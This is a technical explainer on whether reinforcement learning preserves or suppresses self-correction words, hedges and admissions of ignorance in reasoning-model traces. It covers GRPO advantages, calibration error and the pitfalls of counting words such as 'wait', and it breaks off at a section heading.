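# Whether reinforcement learning preserves or suppresses expressions of uncertainty in reasoning models

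## What are expressions of uncertainty in a reasoning trace, and how does reinforcement learning act on them?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and on a hard mathematics problem it can run to thousands of tokens (the words and word fragments a model produces one at a time). Much of a trace is calculation, but it also includes remarks about the calculation, such as second thoughts, qualifications and admissions that something is missing. Developers build reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts many problems and the training algorithm makes the text of successful attempts more likely.

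RL can change how often those remarks appear, but published results differ on whether they become more or less common. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a sudden increase in the use of the word "wait" during training. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, found that RL that rewarded only correct answers markedly suppressed self-correcting phrases in a different model.

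Take the question "How many whole numbers between 1 and 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6?" An invented trace might run:

> There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, which makes 41. Wait, that counts the multiples of 12 twice. There are 8 of those, so the total is 33. The question probably means to include 100 itself, but it only says "between", so I don't know. Answer: 33.

"Wait" is a self-correction marker, a phrase that introduces a recheck of earlier text. "Probably" is a hedge, which weakens a claim without withdrawing it. "I don't know" is admitted ignorance, a statement that the model lacks some knowledge or information. Here the model says it about a detail and still answers, but a model can also give it as the whole answer, which researchers call abstention.

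The three categories come from Wang and colleagues, who call them self-correction, confidence hedging and knowledge gaps, and who count each by matching a list of phrases. The categories can overlap. For example, one real trace in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains a sentence that begins "Wait, maybe f(n) is related to the Möbius function", where "Wait" marks self-correction and "maybe" is a hedge.

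### Words, revisions and confidence

Studies often fail to distinguish between words that express uncertainty in the trace, the revision of a step, and the model's confidence that its answer is right. Any one of these can change without the others changing.

If "Wait" is deleted from the trace above, the correction from 41 to 33 is still there. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word through the training histories of open models. They caution that their counts of the word have a limit, since a model can reflect without writing "wait".

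Reasoning models also often re-check an answer without changing it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 attempts from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and marked every place where a trace arrived at a candidate answer. In over 90% of the passages between one candidate and the next, the answer stayed the same, and for most models fewer than 2% of these passages turned a wrong answer into a right one. These figures cover re-checking in any wording, so they don't measure how often a model writes "wait" without changing its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) examined how sentences open before and after a model settles on its answer, and found "wait" and "but" among the most frequent markers in both places.

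Confidence is a number assigned to an answer. Researchers can ask the model to state a percentage, average the probabilities it gave to its own tokens, or train a probe, a small separate network that reads the model's internal state and predicts whether the answer will be correct. None of these methods requires words like "maybe" in the trace, so two otherwise identical traces could end with stated confidences of 95% and 40%.

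*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) criticizes earlier work for conflating verbal markers with numeric scores and treating abstention as a separate issue. It compares all three on short controlled stories, each with a yes/no question that the evidence either settles or leaves open. When the evidence leaves the question open, a model can show uncertainty by writing "might" instead of "is", by answering "I don't know", or by giving a low score on a scale from 1 to 5.

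Kim and colleagues treat "wait" as a surface sign and self-correction as an action, and they posit an internal assessment of how reliable the reasoning is so far. These three can occur separately but may still be related. On their account, expressing doubt in words matters because a language model generates each token from the text before it, so a written doubt can influence what follows. If they are right, removing the words could also change the model's behaviour.

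### How the training works

The RL discussed here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. Earlier RL for language models mostly used a learned reward model, a second network that estimates which response people would prefer. RLVR instead uses a program that checks the answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and zero otherwise. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* also rewards putting the working inside the required tags, but it does not constrain what the working contains.

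The most common algorithm for RLVR in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It begins by having the model write several complete attempts at the same problem. Each attempt, trace and answer together, is a rollout. The checking program then gives every rollout its reward, and GRPO converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than its group:

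advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In the last step, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token of the rollout. Each token becomes more likely in its context if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the group has four rollouts, two of them correct, and the word "wait" occurs in one correct and one incorrect rollout.

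| Rollout | Final answer | Reward | Advantage | Contains "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 1 | +1 | yes |
| B | correct | 1 | +1 | no |
| C | wrong | 0 | −1 | yes |
| D | wrong | 0 | −1 | no |

The mean reward is 0.5 and every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1. (This divides by the size of the group when computing the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it out. Dividing by one less than the group size gives +0.87 and −0.87, and the signs stay the same.)

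Every token in rollout A gets the same +1, including the decisive step, the commas and "wait". The "wait" in rollout C gets −1 even if rechecking was sensible and the mistake came later. In this group, the two effects on "wait" roughly cancel out. If "wait" had appeared only in C and D, the update would have made it rarer. GRPO can also use a separate reward for each reasoning step, which *DeepSeekMath* calls process supervision. Plain RLVR has no such rewards, so it treats every "wait" in a rollout the same, whether or not it was useful.

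Some details of the arithmetic change how hard the update pushes:

- Groups with nearly all answers right or nearly all wrong produce larger advantages, as the textbook-style *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. With one correct rollout in a group of 16, the group size in *DeepSeek-R1*, the correct rollout gets about +3.87 and each of the others about −0.26.
- If all the answers in a group are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *DAPO* (2025), an open RL recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, therefore discards such groups, along with those in which every answer is wrong.
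- The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each rollout before it averages over rollouts, so a single token in a long rollout carries less weight than one in a short rollout. *DAPO* weights all tokens equally instead.
- GRPO clips its updates to keep them small. With the usual setting of 20%, a token that had a probability of 1% gets no further push once it reaches 1.2%, while a token at 90% has no effective ceiling.

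Many recipes add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference copy, usually the model at the start of training. In effect, the penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, including in how it phrases things. *DeepSeekMath* gave the penalty a weight of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty slows the model's drift from its starting point but sets no fixed limit on it.

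*DAPO* drops the penalty, arguing that a model learning to write long traces has to move far from its starting point. Wang and colleagues also train without it, as do Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. In those runs, no term in the objective pulls the model back towards its original wording.

### Where a run starts

Whether RL "preserves" a phrase depends on what the model wrote before the run began. Two kinds of starting model dominate the experiments.

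One starting point for RL is a plain pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has not been fine-tuned on reasoning traces. Researchers call RL from this point zero-RL, after DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during RL. DeepSeek skipped the fine-tuning stage because it hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover.

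The other is a distilled model, a smaller model that developers have fine-tuned on traces from a teacher model, usually a stronger one. DeepSeek released several, and Wang and colleagues began their main runs from the version with 7 billion parameters. A distilled model picks up its teacher's phrasing as well as its methods. Kou and colleagues counted "wait" 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens in a distilled model with 32 billion parameters, compared with fewer than 0.01 times in the pretrained model it was built from.

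The starting model limits what each experiment can show. If a pretrained model almost never writes "wait", RL has almost nothing to suppress, so an unchanged count after training isn't evidence that RL preserves the word. A distilled model that often writes "wait" could show either an increase or a decrease.

### Calibration and expected calibration error

A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of all the answers to which it attaches 70% confidence, 70% are right. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error, or ECE. In the standard form given in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Lower is better. Here is an invented case with 100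 answers and three bins:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| High | 50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.15. Most of it comes from the high bin, which holds half of the answers and where the model is overconfident. In the low bin the model is underconfident, but ECE counts gaps in both directions equally. Wang and colleagues therefore also report a version that counts only the overconfident bins, which here would be 0.13.

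A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The imaginary model gets 53 of its 100 answers right. If it gave every answer a confidence of 53%, its ECE would be zero, because its confidence would be right on average. Comparing training methods therefore also requires a separate test of whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

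Training can also change calibration while barely changing accuracy. Damani and colleagues trained the same pretrained model in two ways on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model reached 63.0% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37 when rewarded only for correctness, and 62.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.03 when also rewarded for accurate stated confidence. Neither accuracy nor ECE measures how often the traces contain words like "perhaps".

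### Uncertainty as a side effect

The outcome reward has no term for expressions of uncertainty. It gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer, as Damani and colleagues point out, and it gives an abstention the same reward as an error. If "wait", "probably" or "I don't know" becomes rarer or more common under such training, the change is a side effect of rewarding correctness. It could come from the rollouts in which the words occur, from the starting model or from the algorithm's settings. Any such change would also be a side effect in the training that Wang and colleagues propose, which adds a reward for a probe's confidence but none for any phrase. They nevertheless report that their model largely kept the starting model's expressions of uncertainty, while the version trained with GRPO on correctness alone lost much of its self-correction.

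## How are self-correction, hedging and admitted ignorance counted?

Most studies count expressions of uncertainty by searching traces for words on a list. Others use a second language model to mark where the trace expresses doubt or revises something. Both methods produce errors, some large enough to reverse a result.

### Word lists

Wang and colleagues search for 48 phrases in three categories:

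| Category | Phrases |
|---|---|
| Self-correction | actually, hmm, wait, hold on, scratch that, going back, on second thought; let me think, let me verify, let me redo, let me reconsider, let's recalculate; that was wrong, that's wrong, I made a mistake |
| Confidence hedging | apparently, approximately, around, likely, maybe, might, perhaps, possibly, presumably, probably, roughly, unlikely; could be, should be, tends to, it appears, it seems, seems to, seems like; I believe, I guess, I suspect, I think, I'm unsure, I'm not certain |
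| Knowledge gap | I don't know, I'm not sure, not sure; I can't, I cannot; not specified, unclear, without more |

A phrase like "scratch that" is rarely used for anything but self-correction, but many other entries are also ordinary mathematical English. People sit "around" a table, the faces of a die are equally "likely", a sequence "tends to" zero and π is "approximately" 3.14. Each of these adds one to the hedging count without expressing doubt. Similarly, "let me think" may just open a trace, and "I cannot" may state a rule ("I cannot divide by zero here") rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.

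False matches matter less when two models solve the same problems, because phrases like "equally likely" should appear about as often in both sets of traces. But they still make the percentage change in hedging look smaller than it is. If half of the hedging matches are false and a model's real hedging drops by half, the count drops by only a quarter.

The way phrases are sorted into categories can also create an apparent change. "I'm not sure" counts as a knowledge gap, while "I'm unsure" and "I'm not certain" count as hedges. A model that switched from "I'm unsure" to "I'm not sure" would seem to hedge less and admit ignorance more. Because the list includes both "not sure" and "I'm not sure", a single "I'm not sure" counts twice unless the search program removes the overlap.

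Other researchers use the term "uncertainty markers" for a different set of words. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to infer explanations from evidence, lists "may", "could", "somewhat", "often" and "typically", but no self-correction phrases such as "wait". Two papers can therefore both report how many uncertainty markers they found but have counted largely different expressions.

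Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) use a shorter list in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, a follow-up to their paper on strategic information allocation. Its ten markers are "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". The main measure is the sum of the ten counts, so a rise in "maybe" could mask a fall in "wait". The measure doesn't count "I don't know".

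Wang and colleagues report no test of their list, but Kim and colleagues tested theirs. They collected 9,600 traces by having eight reasoning models from four families each attempt 600 mathematics problems twice. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5 copy out every passage that expressed doubt, along with the one to three words that signalled it, which produced about 99,000 passages. The ten markers and their variants, such as "double-check" and "but wait", account for 75% to 93% of the occurrences of the fifteen most common signal phrases in each family.

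Within that range, the models differ in a way that matters for the RL experiments. The listed phrases add up to 93% for the OLMo model but only 75% for DeepSeek's distilled models, and both Wang's and Kim's teams began RL runs from one of the distilled models. About half of the missing 25% is "I think", which makes up 13.0% of the DeepSeek phrases and is on Wang's list but not Kim's.

The test is also one-sided. It shows that where GPT-5 found doubt in common phrasing, one of the markers was usually there. It doesn't show how often "check", "likely" or "actually" occurs where there is no doubt, and in mathematics that is probably the bigger problem. A few invented sentences show how the two lists behave:

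| Sentence | Wang's list | Kim's list | What the sentence does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat six people around a table. | 1 hedge | 0 | restates the problem |
| All six faces are equally likely. | 1 hedge | 1 | states a fact |
| Alternatively, use the law of cosines. | 0 | 1 | offers another method |
| I can't divide by x, since x could equal zero. | 1 knowledge gap | 0 | states a rule |
| That contradicts step 2, so the sign is negative. | 0 | 0 | corrects an error |

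Even "wait" is an imperfect sign of reflection. Kou and colleagues had a panel of annotators judge whether the word was used reflectively in text from OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints (saved copies) from each training stage. The panel judged 2 of 27 occurrences reflective in text from the first stage of pretraining, and 15 of 27 in text from mid-training, a later stage whose data included reasoning traces. Both checkpoints predate any RL, and the share could well be higher in a finished reasoning model.

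A count of "wait" also combines different uses of the word. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) cut traces short at many points, measured the probability that the model would give the right answer from each point, and looked for where this probability jumped. They classify a "wait" before the jump as rethinking and one after it as recall, since the later ones tend to re-check an answer the model has already reached.

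How dominant "wait" looks depends on what the researchers were looking for. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that "wait" made up about 97.2% of the self-reflection keywords detected in DeepSeek-R1's output. When GPT-5 extracted common phrases from the output of DeepSeek's distilled models, "wait" and "but wait" together made up 13.9% of them. The models differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the definitions, because GPT-5 also collected hedges, and "maybe" alone made up 23.5% of the phrases.

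### Counts per rollout and per token

Researchers report marker counts either per rollout or per 1,000 tokens. The two can move in opposite directions if training changes the length of the traces. In this invented case, RL makes them shorter:

| | Tokens per rollout | Markers per rollout | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10,000 | 40 | 4 |
| After RL | 4,000 | 24 | 6 |

Expressions of doubt fall by 40% when counted per rollout but rise by 50% when counted per token. The two measures move in opposite directions because the rollouts also become shorter.

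Real differences in length can be much larger than this. Kim and colleagues gave a distilled model 100 difficult problems, once on their own and once with a full correct solution in the prompt. With the solution, the average response shrank from 13,054 tokens to 1,873, and the average number of markers per response fell from 182.5 to 8.8, a 21-fold drop. The rate per 1,000 tokens fell only threefold, from 14.0 to 4.7. The remaining factor of seven comes from the shorter text.

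Wang and colleagues count expressions of uncertainty both per token and per rollout. Their finding that confidence training largely kept the starting model's expressions of uncertainty comes from the per-token count. But the model trained for confidence writes fewer hedges and fewer knowledge-gap phrases per rollout than the starting model does. A difference in trace length could explain why the two counts give different impressions of how much survived.

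Kou and colleagues use the rate per 1,000 tokens, but they also computed rates per response and per word and found that the models ranked the same on all three. So the choice of unit doesn't always matter, but the only way to know is to compute the rate in more than one unit.

*From Emergence to Control* uses a cruder measure, the share of responses that contain at least one marker. This suits models that seldom reflect, but it is nearly useless for a distilled model that writes "wait" three times per 1,000 tokens. Almost every long trace from such a model will contain the word, even if RL removes half of the occurrences.

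### Model judges

A judge model can in principle exclude "equally likely" from the count and detect a correction that contains no marker. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini as a judge after finding that keywords both missed reflection and flagged it where there was none. The judge removed many false matches but still misclassified some responses, particularly long and complex ones. *ReflCtrl* (2025) uses both methods. It splits traces at blank lines, labels each piece by phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me check", and tests the labels with a judge.

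The judge's instructions define what gets counted. In *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), a step counts as reflection only if it refers explicitly to the model's own reasoning, as in "I may have made a mistake", so plain calculation never counts. Kou and colleagues instead ask whether a sentence changes an earlier value, negates an earlier statement or restarts a derivation. "Let me double-check that sum" is reflection under the first definition but not a revision under the second. A bare "So the total is 33", after an earlier total of 41, is a revision but not reflection.

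Kim and colleagues used a judge, GPT-5.4, as a second check on their ten markers. The judge's examples mostly matched the list, but some of that agreement came from the prompt, which told the judge to count "wait", "hmm", "perhaps" and "maybe". The judge found 21.4 expressions per response in the baseline, while the word list finds about 180 per response for the distilled model, though on problems chosen to be hard for it. The two methods can therefore support each other on the direction of a change, but not on its size.

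Direction isn't safe either, as Kou and colleagues found when they compared two judges with people. They took 60 sentences from OLMo-3, some from the model before RL and some from a checkpoint late in an RL run. (They give the later checkpoint as the final one in their main text and as step 1,900 in an appendix.) A panel of ten annotators with PhD-level training agreed on a label for each sentence through discussion, without seeing the judges' answers. The researchers then weighted the results to estimate what share of all sentences revise something:

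| Who judged | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Human consensus | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

Revisions became much more common after RL according to the human labels, but halved according to the first judge's. Both judges agreed reasonably well with the human panel, scoring 0.64 and 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But kappa doesn't show where the errors fall. The first judge counted far too many revisions in the text from before RL, and errors concentrated in one of the two models can reverse a trend even if the judge labels most sentences correctly.

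The audit is small, and the 95% interval for the human figure of 15.9% runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. It therefore gives a poor estimate of how much revision increased, but it is good evidence against trusting an unchecked judge. On the larger sample, the first judge's labels had shown revisions falling from 18.0 to 13.8 per 100 sentences, which looks like an ordinary publishable result. Kou and colleagues moved this result out of their main text, following a rule they had fixed before the audit. In a separate audit of 40 passages, the same judge detected only 26.8% of the revisions that the panel marked.

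### Temperature, prompts and length limits

Marker counts also depend on how researchers run the model, especially on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At 1.0 the model draws tokens according to its own probabilities, and at lower settings it favours the most likely tokens more strongly.

The final checkpoint of OLMo-3's RL run writes "wait" about 12.7 times per 1,000 tokens at a temperature of 1.0 and 76.5 times at 0.6. The model from before RL writes it about five times at either temperature. So the measured effect of RL is a 2.5-fold increase at 1.0 and a 15-fold increase at 0.6.

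Kou and colleagues also report that 29.1% of the later checkpoint's responses at a temperature of 0.6 reached the length limit, compared with 17.8% for the earlier model. My best guess is that the models were repeating themselves until they reached the limit, but these figures don't establish this. Temperature doesn't always matter this much. At step 400 of the same run, the increase over the starting model was 1.58-fold at a temperature of 1.0 and 1.55-fold when the model always chose the most likely token.

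The rate also depends on the problems and the prompt. In finished responses, the RL-trained OLMo-3 writes "wait" 17.1 times per 1,000 tokens on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 7.4 times on the much harder AIME 2024. On science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, using the benchmark's standard prompt of five worked examples, the rate is 0.22. A model that seems to have stopped using the word may only be imitating the style of its prompt.

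Length limits create a further difficulty, because a response that hits the limit is often an unusual one. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on traces whose sentences opened with "Wait" and then sampled it under two limits:

| Limit in tokens | Responses cut off | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, all responses | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 46.8% | 7.55 | 7.07 |
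| 8,192 | 23.1% | 9.13 | 6.32 |

Raising the limit increased the rate across all responses but lowered it among the finished ones. Neither column is the correct one, because including the cut-off responses also includes any loops, while excluding them removes many of the problems the model found hardest.

### What a comparison has to hold fixed

To compare a model before and after RL, researchers need to use the same problems, prompt, temperature, length limit and phrase list for both. The search should cover every spelling of a phrase, as Kou and colleagues' does, since RL can change "Wait," to "wait" without making the word rarer. Researchers should also report trace length and the share of responses that were cut off alongside any count. Wang and colleagues sampled all their models at a temperature of 0.6 and kept the other settings the same, and Kim and colleagues used one group of settings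 for each starting model. Comparisons within either study are therefore more reliable than comparisons of the raw counts between them.

Researchers cannot hold accuracy fixed, because RL is meant to change it. Hwang and colleagues measured the average probability that a distilled model with 32 billion parameters assigns to "Wait" at the start of a new paragraph. It was 15.4% in traces that ended in a correct answer and 25.8% in traces that ended in a wrong one. If RL raised such a model's accuracy from 40% to 80% without changing how it writes when it is right or when it is wrong, the average would still fall from 21.6% to 17.5%, because fewer traces would be wrong. Separate counts for right and wrong answers would reveal this, but only a test such as Kou and colleagues' injected errors can show whether the model writes "Wait" in response to a mistake.

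The count can vary by chance because of both the sampling of responses and the training run itself. Kou and colleagues sampled the final OLMo-3 checkpoint with six random seeds and found a mean count of 12.7 with a standard deviation of 1.55, which is small compared with the increase since the start of RL. The six samples show how precisely that checkpoint can be measured, but because they all came from a single training run, they don't show whether a second run of the same recipe would end with a similar count.

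## Where do words such as "wait" come from, and what does RL do to them?

Work on open models has traced "wait" mostly to text the models learned from before RL began. Before that work, in early 2025, the common view was that RL itself had taught models to write the word. During RL, the word becomes more frequent in some runs, barely changes in frequency in others, and disappears in at least one experiment.

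### The "aha moment"

The belief goes back to an excerpt in *DeepSeek-R1*. A partly trained R1-Zero is solving an algebra problem (for a > 1, find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x) when it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and returns to the original equation. DeepSeek took this as a sign that a model with the right incentives develops such strategies without being taught them. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an early study of DeepSeek's reasoning models, relayed the claim as the "emergence" of an ability to reconsider earlier text. The journal version of DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), repeated it, and the tutorial *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still reprints the excerpt.

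The revised version of DeepSeek's report supports the excerpt with word counts. Three experts listed ten reflective words, including "wait", "but", "verify" and "mistake", and their total count rose 5- to 7-fold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000 of 10,400.

These counts are hard to interpret because they are totals, as Kou and colleagues point out, and R1-Zero's responses grew much longer over the same period. When Kou's team counted the same ten words per 1,000 tokens along OLMo-3's RL run, the rate less than doubled, from 13.7 to 25.8. The late spikes in "wait" also nearly coincide with step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum rollout length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens and both accuracy and response length jumped. Extra length alone wouldn't make a rare word common, but the higher limit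 may have let long, self-checking attempts finish and earn a reward they would have lost before.

R1-Zero's starting model already wrote "wait" before RL, which is a bigger problem for the claim. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* gave 500 competition problems to this pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and its responses included "Aha" and "wait". One contains the line "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." This is less surprising given DeepSeek's description of the pretraining data. The company says it did not deliberately add synthetic text, but some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and it concludes that the model had seen a significant volume of reasoning traces. R1-Zero reflected more often than V3-Base, so RL probably increased a habit the base model already had.

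Attempts to reproduce the "aha moment" also ran into the counting problem. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), an open zero-RL project, searched its responses for "wait,", "recheck", "retry", "alternatively," and "however,". It reports that around step 680, the reward, the average response length and the length of correct responses containing these patterns all began to climb faster. But when Kou and colleagues sampled the finished models, the 32-billion-parameter version wrote "wait" 4 times in 2.4 million tokens and the 7-billion version never wrote it. The change at step 680 probably had little to do with "wait", and "however," on the same list, is common in ordinary mathematical prose.

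### Where the word enters a model

Kou and colleagues grouped 120 released or final models by their documented training. They sampled the models' responses to all or part of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and counted how often "wait" appeared. They considered the word nearly absent if it appeared less than once per 20,000 tokens (0.05 per 1,000).

| Training route | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Median rate per 1,000 tokens |
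|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL from a model without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on traces, from a model without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Post-training, from a pretrained model with the word | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| RL, from a model with the word | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |
| Starting model not released | 4 of 4 | 4.24 |

"Wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of the 18 zero-RL runs, while median accuracy in those 17 rose by 42.9 percentage points. The runs started from nine pretrained models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families and used several teams' recipes. In one of Kou's own runs, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 16.9% to 76.0%, and the final model wrote no "wait" in 967,101 tokens. Other reflective openers such as "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" didn't replace it. "However" was almost the only opener on the team's list that these models used.

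Some of the accuracy gains are inflated because a pretrained model can score badly just from mishandling the prompt format. Qwen2.5-32B scores 10.8% with Open-Reasoner-Zero's prompt template but 50.4% in another comparison in the study. The result also holds from the higher baseline, where a different zero-RL recipe raised accuracy from 50.4% to 83.8%, again without "wait".

The count of 18 also excludes runs that Kou's team could not properly reproduce. They added this exclusion rule after some early evaluations came out far below the published accuracy. Without the rule, the result is 22 of 23, so the exclusions don't create the pattern.

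The exception is General-Reasoner, a zero-RL recipe applied to Qwen3-4B-Base. The starting model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in real self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Changing the sampling settings moved the rate between 0.14 and 0.37, still far above the starting model's. Kou's team suspect that the starting model already had a latent tendency to write the word, since Qwen3's pretraining included a stage with more reasoning and synthetic data. Their own GRPO run from the same model ended at 0.03, so the recipe or chance must also have mattered.

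Such exceptions should be possible but rare, because GRPO can only reinforce text that appears in a rollout. At General-Reasoner's starting rate, a training step with 512 rollouts, the batch size in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run, would contain roughly one "wait" if each rollout ran to 1,000 tokens. GRPO could reinforce that one occurrence, but whether the word spreads would depend heavily on which rollouts contained it.

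Fine-tuning on reasoning traces has a very different effect. Qwen3-8B went from no occurrences of "wait" as a pretrained model to 3.93 per 1,000 tokens after fine-tuning and RL, and Phi-4 went from none to 1.56 after fine-tuning alone. Of the 14 models, only OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B rarely uses the word, at 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens. It more often uses "but" and "perhaps" as openers.

The figures of 13 in 14 and 1 in 18 are based on different thresholds. A fine-tuned model counted only if it wrote the word at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens, while the threshold for zero-RL models was lower. The contrast is sharper with a single threshold. At 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, all 14 fine-tuned models and one of the 18 zero-RL models write the word. At 0.5, 13 fine-tuned models and no zero-RL models do.

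A model can pick up the link between "wait" and wrong answers from relatively few traces. Hwang and colleagues compared models built on Qwen2.5-32B, one fine-tuned on about 1,000 of DeepSeek-R1's traces and another on about 800,000. In both, "wait" was among the words whose probability was most clearly higher in wrong traces than in right ones, although the gap was smaller in the model with less data. They also found that the words most associated with right and wrong answers hardly changed between distilled models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but did change with the training recipe.

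#### The case of OLMo-3

Most developers don't publish their pretraining data or early checkpoints, so outsiders can't tell when a model picked up a word. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the OLMo-3 models, gives this as a reason for building a fully open alternative. Kou and colleagues used the OLMo-3 checkpoints to trace the arrival of "wait" to mid-training, whose data included reasoning traces. The word's rate rose from 0.04 per 1,000 tokens at the end of the first pretraining stage to 4.03 after mid-training, and was 4.94 in the final pretrained model.

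One weakness of this comparison is that the earlier checkpoint solved only 0.1% of the problems, so its text may hardly have resembled mathematical working at all. The timing also doesn't show which training examples were responsible. Still, this model used "wait" often before RL, and several other recent pretrained models write it too: MiMo-7B (4.95 per 1,000 tokens), SmolLM3-3B (4.18) and four Qwen3.5 models (0.93 to 1.96). For models like these, "zero-RL" now means only that no separate fine-tuning stage came before RL, not that the model had never seen reasoning traces.

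Training before RL can also remove the word "wait". OLMo-2, the previous generation, wrote it 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens after pretraining and not at all after its first round of fine-tuning. Someone who compared only the pretrained model with the finished one, which also went through RL, could wrongly attribute the loss to RL.

### RL on models that already write "wait"

When the starting model already uses the word, RL has something to work on, and the results spread out. These are Kou and colleagues' rates per 1,000 tokens over all responses, including those cut off by the length limit:

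| Model after RL | Starting model | Before RL | After RL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | pretrained | 5.07 | 12.68 | 2.50 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | fine-tuned on traces | 3.77 | 6.65 | 1.76 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | fine-tuned on traces | 1.56 | 2.58 | 1.65 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | pretrained | 4.95 | 6.62 | 1.34 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | fine-tuned on traces | 3.86 | 4.52 | 1.17 |
| Light-R1-14B | distilled | 3.77 | 4.01 | 1.06 |
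| OLMo-3.1 32B Think | fine-tuned on traces | 4.52 | 4.23 | 0.94 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | distilled | 5.04 | 4.15 | 0.82 |

The rate in OLMo-3 RL-Zero rose to a peak of 17.0 at step 1,900 and had fallen to about 12.5 by the final checkpoint.

RL also changed how this model wrote "wait". The share of occurrences spelled "Wait," with a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, as phrases like "Wait no" became common. The share that were repetitions like "Wait, wait" almost doubled, and sentences beginning with the word shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1. On one problem that three checkpoints all solved, the word appeared 10 times before RL, 16 times midway and 36 times at the end, although the last trace was only about 28% longer than the first. The first trace contains "Wait, is that correct?", while the last contains "Wait, 2 is 2/1," which restates a value that was already right, so at least some of the increase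 looks like mannerism. But the trained model also wrote "wait" after deliberately planted errors more often than it did before RL, so mannerism doesn't explain all of the increase.

In the two OLMo-3 Think models, where RL followed fine-tuning on traces and preference tuning, the rate barely moved. Kou's team generalize this in their abstract, saying that RL after supervised fine-tuning barely changes how often the word appears. Their own table doesn't support that, since the rate rose by well over half in both MiMo-7B and Phi-4 when RL followed fine-tuning. Having little left to learn doesn't seem to explain the Think models' result. Their accuracy on these problems rose by less than two points, but MiMo-7B-RL gained only two points and its rate still rose by 76%.

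DeepScaleR's rate falls when all responses are counted, but rises from 3.65 to 4.07 when only finished responses are. Its starting model probably produced many long responses full of "wait" that never reached an answer, and RL made these less common.

#### A different recipe from the same starting model

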